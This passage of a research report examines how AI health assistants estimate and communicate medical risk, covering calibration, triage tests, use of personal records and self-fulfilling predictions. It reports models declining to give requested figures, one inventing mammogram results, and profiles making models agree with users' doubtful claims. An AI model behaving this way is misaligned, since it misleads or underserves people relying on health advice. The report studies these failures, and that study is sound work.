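| Calibration slope | 1.11 | 0.51 |
| Real risk when the system predicts 10% | 0.5% | 23% |
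| Real risk when the system predicts 50% | 5% | 49% |
| Real risk when the system predicts 90% | 38% | 74% |

The last three rows follow from the intercept and slope if the researchers estimated the two together. In Regensburg the system ranked children almost perfectly but greatly overestimated their risk. In Düsseldorf the intercept was almost ideal, but the slope shows that the predictions were much too extreme. The good intercept was probably luck, because appendicitis was far more common there and that would offset a tendency to overestimate.

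Almost all of the drop in accuracy in Düsseldorf came from applying the risk model to a different hospital rather than from using the language model. XGBoost classified 81.1% of the children there correctly when it received the original table of facts, and 80.7% when Llama extracted the facts from text. Recalibration improved the figures at both hospitals, but the researchers estimated and tested each correction on the same children. They advise reading the system's outputs as relative scores.

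The system still missed fewer cases than language models that answered alone. In Düsseldorf it missed 15 of 230 cases of appendicitis, compared with 78 for GPT-5.5, 76 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67 for OpenAI's o3-pro. But it raised false alarms for 43 of the 71 children without appendicitis, compared with 10, 13 and 16 respectively for those models. The language models gave only yes-or-no answers, so the researchers could not compare calibration. When the researchers swapped the two halves of each note, which left the facts unchanged, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 75% to 62% in Regensburg and rose from 71% to 80% in Düsseldorf. The system's accuracy fell by about four percentage points at both sites.

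These results probably overstate how well the extraction step works, because Llama itself wrote the notes from the tables. Real notes contain abbreviations, copied text and contradictions. The list of facts also includes length of stay, which is not known when a child arrives. If XGBoost uses it, part of the near-perfect ranking in Regensburg comes from information that a doctor would not have at that point.

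### From a number to a sentence

Even a perfectly calibrated number can become misleading when an assistant puts it into words. European guidance for describing side effects uses "common" for a risk of 1% to 10%. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, compare this with earlier research in which people took the word to mean about 59% on average. Four chatbots from early 2025 also gave figures above the official range:

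| Source | Meaning of "common" |
|---|---|
| European guidance | 1–10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.5% |
| Grok 2.0 | 24.5% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 65.5% |
| People, on average | 58.7% |

Suppose a drug causes a side effect in 4% of users, and an assistant correctly calls it common. Readers who take the word to mean 59% would expect 590 cases among 1,000 users, but only 40 would occur. Relative to what these readers expect, the O:E ratio is 0.07, although the original prediction was right. The word "common" also doesn't distinguish a person whose risk is 1.5% from one whose risk is 9%.

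When asked to put a number on such words, the four chatbots declined in 31% to 94% of replies if they had no instructions to give one. They declined more often when the question described a serious condition or used anxious language.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how language models put numerical predictions into words. They simulated 100 predictions that differed in likelihood and certainty, and gave each to nine models as a list of 100 sampled probabilities. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for certainty. The researchers scored consistency by whether a model repeated its choice for the same input, and calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1, by whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers.

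Most of the nine models were consistent, but only GPT-5.4 did very well on likelihood, with a calibration score of 0.96. Its choices differed from experts' definitions of the phrases by eight percentage points on average, compared with 24 to 41 for most other models. All nine tended to overstate likelihood.

For certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models described nearly every prediction as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". The study's measure of certainty is much like the effective sample size and ranged from 50 to 950, so a patient whose estimate is based on 50 similar people could get the same description as one whose estimate is based on 950. Stating the likelihood and sample size in the prompt did not improve the scores, so the difficulty is in choosing the words.

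The certainty scores may somewhat underrate the models. For a likelihood of 50%, the 95% range was about 36% to 64% for the least certain prediction in the test and about 47% to 53% for the most certain, so calling both "somewhat certain" is defensible. When the researchers measured certainty by the variance of the predictions instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

### Connecting assistants to risk calculators

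These findings support connecting an assistant to validated risk calculators, so that it collects the facts, runs an established equation and reports the result. A calculator gives the same answer for the same inputs, however the user words the question. Testers can also validate it and recalibrate it for a region without changing the assistant. For any question a well-tested calculator covers, the calculator is a better source for the number than the language model.

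The assistant can still give an equation the wrong facts. The heart-attack equation gives an 80-year-old man with low blood pressure and a normal heart rate a 30% risk of death. If the assistant misses the low blood pressure, the equation returns 9.6%, and nothing in the result shows the mistake. The check in the appendicitis system would not catch it either, because a normal blood pressure is a plausible value.

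The assistant also has to choose a calculator that suits the person, because an equation returns a number even for people whose risk it tends to underestimate, such as those treated for HIV. Distribution shift affects calculators too, as the Düsseldorf results show. Many questions have no suitable calculator, and Arshi and colleagues found that most published models are never externally validated.

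A language model's ranking of patients by risk may be useful where no calculator exists, since Zhan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B ranked patients about as well as text classifiers trained on hundreds of labelled records. Its raw probabilities would need correction with local outcomes before anyone used them as risk estimates. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that giving an assistant a statistical model does not by itself correct how the assistant describes risk in words, so an assistant with an accurate calculator should show the number along with any verbal description.

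## What changes when an assistant is given a person's records

Most people who ask an assistant about their health want advice, not a probability. A connected record can improve the advice by supplying facts the user did not think to mention. It can also make the advice worse if the assistant gives too much weight to an old illness, treats an outdated entry as current, or uses what it knows about the user as a reason to agree with them.

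### Google's comparison in detail

For the Google study described earlier, Sayres and colleagues collected 2,257 questions. About 880 were short web searches, about 520 followed common patterns in chatbot conversations, and about 850 came from notes of patients' phone calls to their care teams. They matched these questions with 1,945 de-identified records from nine US health systems, and used a language model to check that each question was plausible for the person in the record.

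Gemini 3.0 Flash answered every question three times, once with no record, once with a summary that averaged 269 words, and once with the full notes. An automated rater scored all the answers, and clinicians scored the answers to 95 of the questions. Both could see the whole record, even when Gemini had seen only the summary or nothing.

| Average rating for the 95 questions, from −1 to 1 | No record | Summary | Full notes |
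|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, clinicians | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Helpfulness, automated rater | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Safety, clinicians | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

One case involved a 16-year-old girl's record and a question about what a fast heart rate means. Without the record, Gemini explained the condition in general terms. With the full notes, it linked her heart rate to her weight loss and tiredness, and explained the thyroid and blood tests her doctor had ordered. The clinician rated the first answer "slightly helpful" and the second "extremely helpful".

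The study's design favoured answers that used the record. Raters who know that a girl is losing weight will mark down a general answer, although she might have found it useful. The researchers also told Gemini to explain its reasoning and consider several diagnoses when it had a record, but not otherwise. This difference in instructions probably mattered little, because giving Gemini more guidance brought only modest improvements.

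Clinicians rated the summary and the full notes about equally helpful. The automated rater rated the full notes higher and gave far higher ratings overall than the clinicians did, which matters because the study's error rates come from this rater.

The evidence on safety is weaker. The paper reports no significant change in the clinicians' safety ratings, although its own table has one exception, in which they judged harm less likely with full notes than with no record (p = 0.034). A modest improvement in safety is plausible, but 95 questions are too few to measure it well or to rule out rare dangerous answers. Even if none of the 95 answers had been dangerous, the true rate could have been as high as 3%.

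The raters judged the content of the answers, and nobody observed outcomes. The study therefore cannot show whether people with connected records seek care sooner, take their medicines more safely or become healthier. The records were unusually full, with an average of eight chronic conditions per person, so the study provides little evidence about people with sparse records.

### Anchoring on a known history

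Anchoring means giving too much weight to one piece of information, often the first or most prominent. Sayres and colleagues found anchoring in several answers that used a record. When asked "How do you treat skin redness?", Gemini suggested treatments only for conditions related to the person's history: hand dermatitis, lymphoedema (swelling caused by poor drainage of fluid) and allergic reactions. Clinicians considered the answer potentially harmful because it ignored other causes and did not clearly tell the person to see a doctor.

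An answer that considers only the condition in a person's records can be right for most people and still be dangerous. Suppose a history of dermatitis raises the chance that new redness is dermatitis to 70%, leaving a 25% chance of another harmless condition and a 5% chance of a spreading infection. An answer about dermatitis alone would then be correct for seven in ten people with that history, but it could delay treatment for the one in 20 who needs it urgently.

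A model can also give too much weight to an old event. One person asked about care after a skin biopsy, and Gemini answered as if the question were about a biopsy from three years earlier. Clinicians thought a more recent biopsy was more likely, because the record contained later appointments.

Sometimes Gemini found the right facts but missed what they implied. For a person with possible bronchitis, it correctly mentioned a history of blood clots and the use of a combined contraceptive pill, but did not warn that this pill is a concern for someone who has had blood clots. In another case, the question was about the signs of syphilis, and Gemini overlooked a possible exposure in the record.

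### Errors about time and invented results

The most common errors were about time. The automated rater found them in 2.8% of the answers that used the summary and 5.7% of those that used full notes. Gemini treated discontinued medicines as current, used old test results in place of recent ones and miscalculated the length of pregnancies. When one person asked about a laboratory culture taken in November, Gemini explained it by citing an abscess and a course of antibiotics from August, which would have ended months earlier.

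Full notes probably cause more of these errors because they contain many more entries, most of them out of date. The largest relative increase was for web searches, from 1.6% to 4.8%. These were the most general questions, so they needed a long history least.

If 5.7% of answers contain a time error and the errors are independent, a person who asks ten questions has about a 45% chance of getting at least one. But the errors probably cluster in long or confusing records, so fewer people would be affected, though each of them would see more errors.

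Gemini also made up mammogram results when one person asked about results that were not in the record and it had only the summary. With the full notes, it identified the results as missing. In other answers it attributed a relative's illness to the patient, or multiplied a dose by the number of daily doses and got too high a total. Any risk estimate based on such an answer would start from wrong facts, even if the calculation were sound.

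The researchers then had a second program revise every answer that the automated rater had flagged. Among the answers based on full notes, the number with time errors fell from 162 to 4, and the number with unsupported facts fell from 57 to 23. The same rater scored the revised answers, so the revisions may have removed only the errors it can detect. Still, the result suggests that many time errors are easy to fix once detected.

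### A triage test of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, within days of ChatGPT Health's launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a person needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results and vital signs. Each of the 60 versions had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender, mentioned an obstacle to getting care, or added a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 answers.

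ChatGPT Health's selling point was that users could connect their records, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). But the researchers' description of the test mentions no connected records, and every prompt told the assistant to use only the information in the message. The test therefore measured the assistant without a record. The version that included measurements is closest to what happens when a user pastes in new test results.

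Three physicians had agreed on the right level of urgency for each vignette. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels, and ChatGPT Health chose an acceptable level in 96% of those answers. The other half had a single correct level:

| Correct level | Answers | Not urgent enough | Too urgent | Correct with measurements | Correct without measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
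| A: monitor at home | 128 | – | 65% | 66% | 5% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 6% | 1% | 97% | 89% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 1% | 22% | 86% | 68% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 64 | 52% | – | 44% | 53% |

ChatGPT Health gave much better advice about harmless complaints when it was given measurements. Without them, it told nearly everyone with a harmless complaint to see a doctor. For emergencies, its accuracy was slightly lower with measurements, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

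News reports concentrated on the 52% of emergencies that received advice to wait, but this figure comes from 64 answers to just two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. A reviewer points out, in the reports published with the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues, that the 16 variants barely changed the answers, so the test contained far less independent evidence than you would expect from the number of answers.

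The researchers later added four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Across all six emergency scenarios, the error rate was 17%. This figure also depends on the choice of scenarios, so neither percentage estimates how often real users in an emergency would get bad advice.

The explanations are more informative than the rate. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide level was an early sign of trouble, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In some ketoacidosis answers, it identified the condition correctly but recommended an appointment within a day or two.

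Extra information in the message sometimes changed the advice for poor reasons. When a vignette had two acceptable levels, 3% of answers moved away from the usual level, and a reassuring remark from family or friends raised this to 13%. About half of these moves were towards less urgent care. In a scenario about suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. In another such scenario, the banner appeared more often when the results were included, so the researchers found no consistent rule. Normal blood tests have no bearing on whether a suicidal person needs a helpline, and a connected record would supply many such irrelevant facts.

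ChatGPT Health's stated confidence did not help identify its mistakes. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and had no detectable relationship with accuracy among answers to the same vignette.

OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it keeps updating the model, according to Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*. OpenAI also says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment (Healthcare Brew, 2026). This disclaimer is a weak defence, since people who ask whether to go to hospital will act on the answer. The objection about typical use is stronger, because few people write to a chatbot in the researchers' format or forbid it to ask questions.

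### Replications with other models

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and changed the wording of the question and the form of the answer. Two language models converted the free-text answers into the four levels of urgency.

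| Wording of the question | Form of the answer | Acceptable level, all vignettes | Emergencies rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Explanation and one letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter | 84% | 21% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 79% | 50% |

The emergency figures come from the same four vignettes as the original 52%, and range from 17% to 50% for the same models and medical facts. When the models answered patients in free text, every answer scored as not urgent enough was classed as level C, one step below the emergency department. A typical reply to the patient with ketoacidosis symptoms advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. This was scored as a C because the rules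 counted only the main recommendation. A physician who reviewed 23 of the free-text answers rated 20 of them safe.

In 60% of the free-text answers, the recommendation depended on information the model lacked, such as a glucose reading. A patient could supply it in a real conversation, but the test ended after one reply. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji also argues that performance in real triage is the decisive test, and he thinks clinicians still have the advantage there.

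The replication is good evidence that 52% is not a stable error rate, but it does not establish that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers could not get access to the product in Australia. In the original data for the single variant they used, ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough for one of the four emergencies, but four cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Most models also gave the asthma vignette without measurements a low urgency rating in every format. The reviewing physician did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for that patient, so part of the error rate reflects disagreement among doctors.

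In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that natural wording restores the models' performance, based on 17 scenarios they had written with the help of language models. They withdrew the general claim after using the original vignettes, where natural wording with free-text answers did slightly worse.

Their results support giving an assistant a person's measurements. In free text, the models chose an acceptable level for 85% of the vignettes with measurements and 73% of those without. With measurements, ratings that were not urgent enough fell from 103 to 34, and ratings that were too urgent fell from 94 to 76. But the vignettes contained a few current, relevant and correct measurements, whereas a real record would mix these with years of old ones.

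### Whether the errors are pulled to the middle

Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School says language models are "least safe at the clinical extremes" (quoted in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026). This resembles the calibration error in which predictions are too close to the average. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a similar cause, that extreme cases are underrepresented in the training data.

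The scale itself produces part of the pattern, because any error at level A is necessarily too urgent and any error at level D is necessarily not urgent enough. Levels B and C are a fairer test of whether answers are pulled toward the middle, because errors there can go either way. Those errors mostly went away from the middle. At level B, 6% of answers were not urgent enough and 1% were too urgent. At level C, 1% were not urgent enough and 22% were too urgent.

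Errors were still much more common at the two ends (65% and 52%) than at levels B and C (7% and 23%), and the scale does not explain this. The errors at each end probably have different causes. For harmless complaints, missing information seems to be the main cause, since measurements cut the errors from 95% to 34%. An assistant that knows little about a person may reasonably recommend an appointment, because a missed illness usually does more harm than an unnecessary visit. Its advice can therefore be too cautious even if its estimate of the risk is accurate.

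Most of the errors on emergencies came from one asthma scenario, while all 128 answers about textbook emergencies were right. A general pull towards the middle triage levels should have caused errors there too. The results fit better with Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT Health failed when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop. The test recorded triage decisions and no predicted risks, so a calibration slope cannot be calculated. The errors are consistent with badly calibrated risk estimates but do not demonstrate them.

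### The same advice with and without a user's profile

Tests with invented patients don't show what happens in real conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected full ChatGPT histories, up to February 2026, from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who agreed to share them. Among 202,590 conversations, they found 15,555 about health.

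A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7, and the researchers treated a score of 3 or below as high-risk. Gemini first saw only the conversation. It then rescored the same replies with a profile of the user, which another model had compiled from that user's earlier chats. The profile included details about chronic illness, mental health, family and finances, among other things. The study used no medical records.

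The researchers could do this for 5,657 conversations from 427 users:

| | Scored without the profile | Scored with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk conversations | 29.3% | 44.9% |
| Average score, all users | Higher | Lower by 0.69 points |

About 1,030 conversations moved into the high-risk group and about 150 moved out of it. Scores for fitness advice changed most. In one conversation, ChatGPT had recommended heavy lifting. Gemini scored this advice 6 without the user's profile and 1 with it, because the profile showed that the user had had surgery on the small intestine and heavy lifting could cause a hernia.

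The study shows that a safety test that ignores the user can miss a danger specific to that person. It does not show how an assistant's advice changes when it has a profile, because ChatGPT's replies were the same in both rounds. An assistant that knew about the surgery might have suggested gentler exercises, which would support connecting records. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that in the high-risk cases they examined, users had usually already told ChatGPT the important fact, in the same conversation or an earlier one. That suggests having the information is not enough, but the study did not record which earlier chats ChatGPT could draw on for each reply.

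The size of the increase is also uncertain. In the second round, the researchers told Gemini to look for extra risks in the user's age, illnesses, finances and family life, and allowed it to subtract a point for a very vulnerable user, enough to turn a score of 4 into a high-risk 3. They reply that Gemini's separate ratings for the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of warnings all worsened too, although their definitions had not changed. This is only a partial answer, because Gemini made those ratings after the same search for vulnerabilities.

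A better check would be to give Gemini a different user's profile, much as Shmatko and colleagues tested Delphi-2M by shuffling medical histories between participants. If that profile lowered the scores almost as much, most of the increase would come from how Gemini reacts to any list of problems. The intestinal surgery example shows that some of the changes are well founded, but no clinician checked how many are.

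The participants were paid crowdworkers, and the 427 users with profiles had riskier conversations than the rest even in the first round. The rates therefore do not apply to all ChatGPT users. The researchers also did not observe whether anyone followed the advice or came to harm.

### Profiles that make a model agree too readily

A profile can also change how willing a model is to contradict the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models with 3,298 messages, each suited to one of 953 invented people and designed to tempt the model into agreeing. They counted an answer as inappropriate agreement only if it accepted a claim that deserved a correction or a caveat. An automated grader applied this rule and matched human judgements on about 92% of test items.

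The researchers then compared the answers to the same messages with different material placed before them:

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the person asking | +7.0 points |
| The same profile, then a long unrelated science conversation | +2.4 points |
| Long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
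| Profile of a different person | Little change |
| Long unrelated science conversation | −1.5 points |

The four-country study has no check like the comparison with a different person's profile. That comparison shows that the models became more agreeable when the profile fitted the person's claim, rather than whenever a profile was present. This may be because a matching profile makes a doubtful claim seem more plausible.

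The increase appeared in all 14 models but ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A large increase is therefore not inevitable, and the average over 14 models is a poor guide to any particular product. The study used synthetic people and no medical records, and the messages covered general subjects such as facts, morals and the user's own work. It measured how sensitive models are to a profile under deliberate pressure, not how often the effect occurs in ordinary use.

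In the Google study of health questions, an automated rater checked whether answers played down abnormal results or gave false reassurance, and found a problem in fewer than 1% of answers based on full notes. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because most of the questions were neutral. A harder case would be a man with a long history of anxiety who writes that his chest pain is surely just anxiety again. His record makes the claim more plausible, so anchoring on the record and the tendency to agree with him would both push the answer toward anxiety.

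The position of the profile may also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the strongest effect when a short profile came directly before the message, and a weaker one when a long conversation separated them. Clinicians in the Google study found short summaries as helpful as full notes, and the summaries caused fewer time errors. A developer who chooses a summary for those reasons should test whether it makes the assistant slower to correct a user's mistaken belief.

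## From a predicted risk to advice

A man with a 10% risk of a heart attack, predicted from his records, usually wants to know whether to take a drug, change his diet or do nothing. Advice depends on what would happen to him under each option. Even a perfectly calibrated prediction doesn't provide this, because it describes what happened to people like him under the care they received.

### Risk under the care people received

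In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the project's programs, which learned rules from past records, produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

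Suppose that 5% of these asthma patients die when treated in intensive care and 20% would die if sent home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for them is perfectly calibrated. But a hospital that sent home everyone with a predicted risk under 8% would raise deaths among them from 50 to 200 per 1,000.

On one dataset the project's neural networks ranked patients much better than logistic regression (c-statistic 0.86 against 0.77). The researchers still considered them too risky to use, because nobody could see what else the networks had learned. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could change the weight on asthma by hand. Caruana and colleagues found the pattern again in 14,199 patients, using a newer kind of model that shows each predictor's effect as a graph. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the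 risk, and suspected the same cause.

Correcting the asthma weight makes the model safer but makes it look worse when tested on the old records. Few asthma patients in those records died, so the corrected predictions for them would appear too high.

The difference between the two kinds of risk is easier to see in symbols:

predicted risk = P(event | characteristics)

risk under a choice = P(event if the person did *a* | characteristics)

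Here *a* is an action such as starting a drug. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls the first quantity the risk "under current care". Its examples include QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. QRISK3's developers ignored statins that people started during the follow-up period. Suppose that someone's ten-year risk is 12% without a statin and 8% with one, and that half of all similar people started one. The model would predict 10%, which doesn't match the person's risk with or without a statin.

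Including a treatment as a predictor doesn't show how the treatment changes a patient's risk. The PREDICT model of cardiovascular disease, built on the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders, gives one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure drugs a five-year risk of 11%. If a doctor enters that she doesn't take the drugs and changes nothing else, the predicted risk falls to 8%. The drugs almost certainly don't cause the extra three percentage points. People who take them tend to have had high blood pressure for years, and the model has no predictor for that history.

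An assistant connected to this calculator could easily make the mistake. A user might ask what would happen if she stopped her tablets, and the assistant could rerun the equation without them and report a lower risk. That advice would be dangerous even if both figures were well calibrated.

A model developed only on treated patients also cannot show whether treatment is better than no treatment. EuroSCORE's developers studied only people who had heart surgery, so the model cannot estimate a patient's risk without the operation. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide who should get it.

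### Warnings that change the outcome

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts when people act on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts two cases. A warning that a patient is likely to return to hospital can lead staff to prevent the return. A prediction that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

In the first case, a good model looks wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk without treatment for each of 1,000 people, and doctors treat all of them with a drug that halves the risk. About 100 events occur instead of the expected 200, for an O:E ratio of 0.5. A hospital might mistake this for drift over time and recalibrate the predictions to 10%. If its doctors treat only people with a risk above 15%, they would then stop treating this group, and about 200 events would occur.

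In the second case, a harmful model appears accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. Stem-cell transplant recipients might fall below this threshold. Their survival could then get worse because they no longer receive ECMO, and doctors would not notice if ECMO improved enough to help them.

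According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a prediction fulfils itself when people find it credible and use it, the outcome is sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome occurs. The definition includes predictions that change only how the outcome comes about, as when a patient who would have died anyway dies after doctors withdraw treatment. Nobody can then learn whether treatment would have worked. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that a model learning from new data should give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would slow the feedback from predictions into the data, but if doctors stop treating a whole group, the model will have few uninfluenced outcomes to learn from.

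A chat assistant can discourage a user from asking for a treatment, even though it does not control who receives it. A person who reads that a therapy rarely helps at their stage of illness may never mention it to a doctor.

### When an accurate model does harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when using a prediction model can harm patients without any loss of discrimination. It calls a model harmful if its use leaves some group of patients worse off than before, and self-fulfilling if its c-statistic stays the same or rises once doctors use it.

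Their main example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in people with end-stage cancer. A medical centre that has treated everyone wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because they have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

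The table gives invented numbers for this example and for an opposite one, in which doctors start giving a preventive drug to people at high risk of a heart attack. Each example has two groups of 100 people. In the first example, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months, both before and after the change. In the second example, 10% of low-risk people have a heart attack, both before and after.

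| | Radiotherapy | Heart drug |
|---|---|---|
| Who got it before | Everyone | No one |
| Who gets it with the model | Slow-growing tumours only | High-risk people only |
| Group whose care changes | Fast-growing tumours | High-risk people |
| Effect on that group | Survival falls from 40% to 20% | Heart attacks fall from 30% to 15% |
| c-statistic before | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| c-statistic after | 0.71 | 0.56 |

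The model that leads to 20 deaths within six months now appears to rank patients better, because the difference between its two groups has grown, while the model that prevents 15 heart attacks appears to have become worse. A hospital that monitored only the c-statistic would keep the harmful model and might withdraw the useful one.

Calibration shows that something has changed but not whether the change is good. In both examples, the O:E ratio is 0.5 in the group whose care changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. It may still be useful for other purposes, such as the care planning and psychological support that van Geloven and colleagues mention.

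The proofs assume that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, that the new rule treats only people on one side of a threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same. They also allow only one yes-or-no characteristic. Under these conditions, if a treatment helps everyone, a rule that reserves it for people with a good outlook is always self-fulfilling. The rule does harm if any of the people it excludes used to receive the treatment. Both results hold however accurate the model was in earlier tests. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful rules raised the c-statistic by more than 0.1.

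In practice, care is rarely all or nothing and doctors often override a rule, so these results don't show how often the harm occurs. They do show that good discrimination after a model's release is not evidence that the model helps patients. The risk of harm is greatest when people take a poor prognosis as a reason to give less care.

### Thresholds and net benefit

A person who knows their correct risk still needs a threshold, the lowest risk at which they would act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, show how the threshold depends on the treatment. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people. At a starting risk of 10%, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug lowers the risk by a fifth, the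 threshold is 5%.

A person's records can therefore change the threshold as well as the risk. If a history of bleeding doubles someone's chance of the side effect, the threshold for the first drug rises to 20%. The threshold also depends on the person's preferences. Vickers and colleagues describe a patient with school-age children who would accept an unnecessary biopsy to avoid missing a cancer, and another who dislikes invasive procedures. Medical records seldom contain this information, so an assistant would have to ask the patient.

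The threshold also sets a rate of exchange between mistakes. A man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below it, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to score a whole strategy:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of people with the disease whom the strategy selects, FP is the number without the disease whom it selects, n is the total number of people and t is the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, four unnecessary biopsies cancel out the benefit of finding one cancer.

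The invented example near the start of the report had 1,000 people, 115 of whom had the event, and a second model that doubled every risk. If the event is cancer and the threshold is 20%, the strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Biopsies | Cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Net benefit per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 200 | 60 | 140 | 25 |
| Doubled model | 500 | 90 | 410 | −12.5 |
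| Biopsy everyone | 1,000 | 115 | 885 | −106 |
| Biopsy no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The accurate model is worth as much as finding 25 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. The doubled model is worse than doing no biopsies, although both models have a c-statistic of 0.72. It leads to biopsies for 300 people who have a real risk of 10% and would not choose a biopsy if they knew that.

Underestimating risk does harm when the threshold is low. If a third model halved every predicted risk and the threshold were 4%, it would miss the 25 cancers in the lowest-risk group. Its net benefit would be 73 per 1,000, compared with 78 for biopsying everyone.

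At any one threshold, miscalibration alone cannot make a model worse than both treating everyone and treating no one. That can happen only if the people the model selects have a lower event rate than the people it doesn't select, which means its ranking is wrong too. Some miscalibration does no harm. The heart-attack model described earlier overestimates high risks, but Riley and colleagues found that it had a positive net benefit at every threshold below 44% and did better than treating everyone.

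Net benefit works best for diagnosis, because a biopsy does not change whether a man already has cancer. For predictions about the future, the calculation usually relies on outcomes under past care and assumes that acting on a high predicted risk helps the patient. The pneumonia model could have had a high net benefit in the old records and still have caused deaths by sending asthma patients home.

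### Trials of treatments, advice and single patients

A randomised trial measures the effect of a treatment directly, because chance decides who receives it. Van Geloven and colleagues note that trials are the only data from which ordinary prediction methods can estimate a person's risk under each option. But trials are often small and have strict entry rules, so they include few unusual people. They also measure averages, so a drug that lowers the event rate from 10% to 8% may have prevented events in two people per 100 and harmed no one, or prevented events in five and caused them in three.

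Researchers can also randomise which clinicians receive a prediction model, then compare outcomes between the patients of clinicians who have it and of those who don't. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this design, a cluster randomised trial, the best test. It measures the effect of the model together with everything people do in response.

*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates those responses into steps. The recommendation has to reach the clinician, the clinician may follow or change it, and the patient may not receive the treatment the clinician intended. Two hospitals that use the same model and follow its recommendations equally often can get different results if clinicians override it mainly for high-risk patients at one and for low-risk patients at the other. Agreement between the recommendation and the treatment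 is also weak evidence that the model influenced the decision, since the clinician might have chosen the same treatment anyway.

If users who followed a health assistant's advice stayed healthier, the company that makes it cannot conclude that the advice helped, because people who follow advice may differ from those who ignore it. Randomly offering the assistant to some people and not others would avoid this problem.

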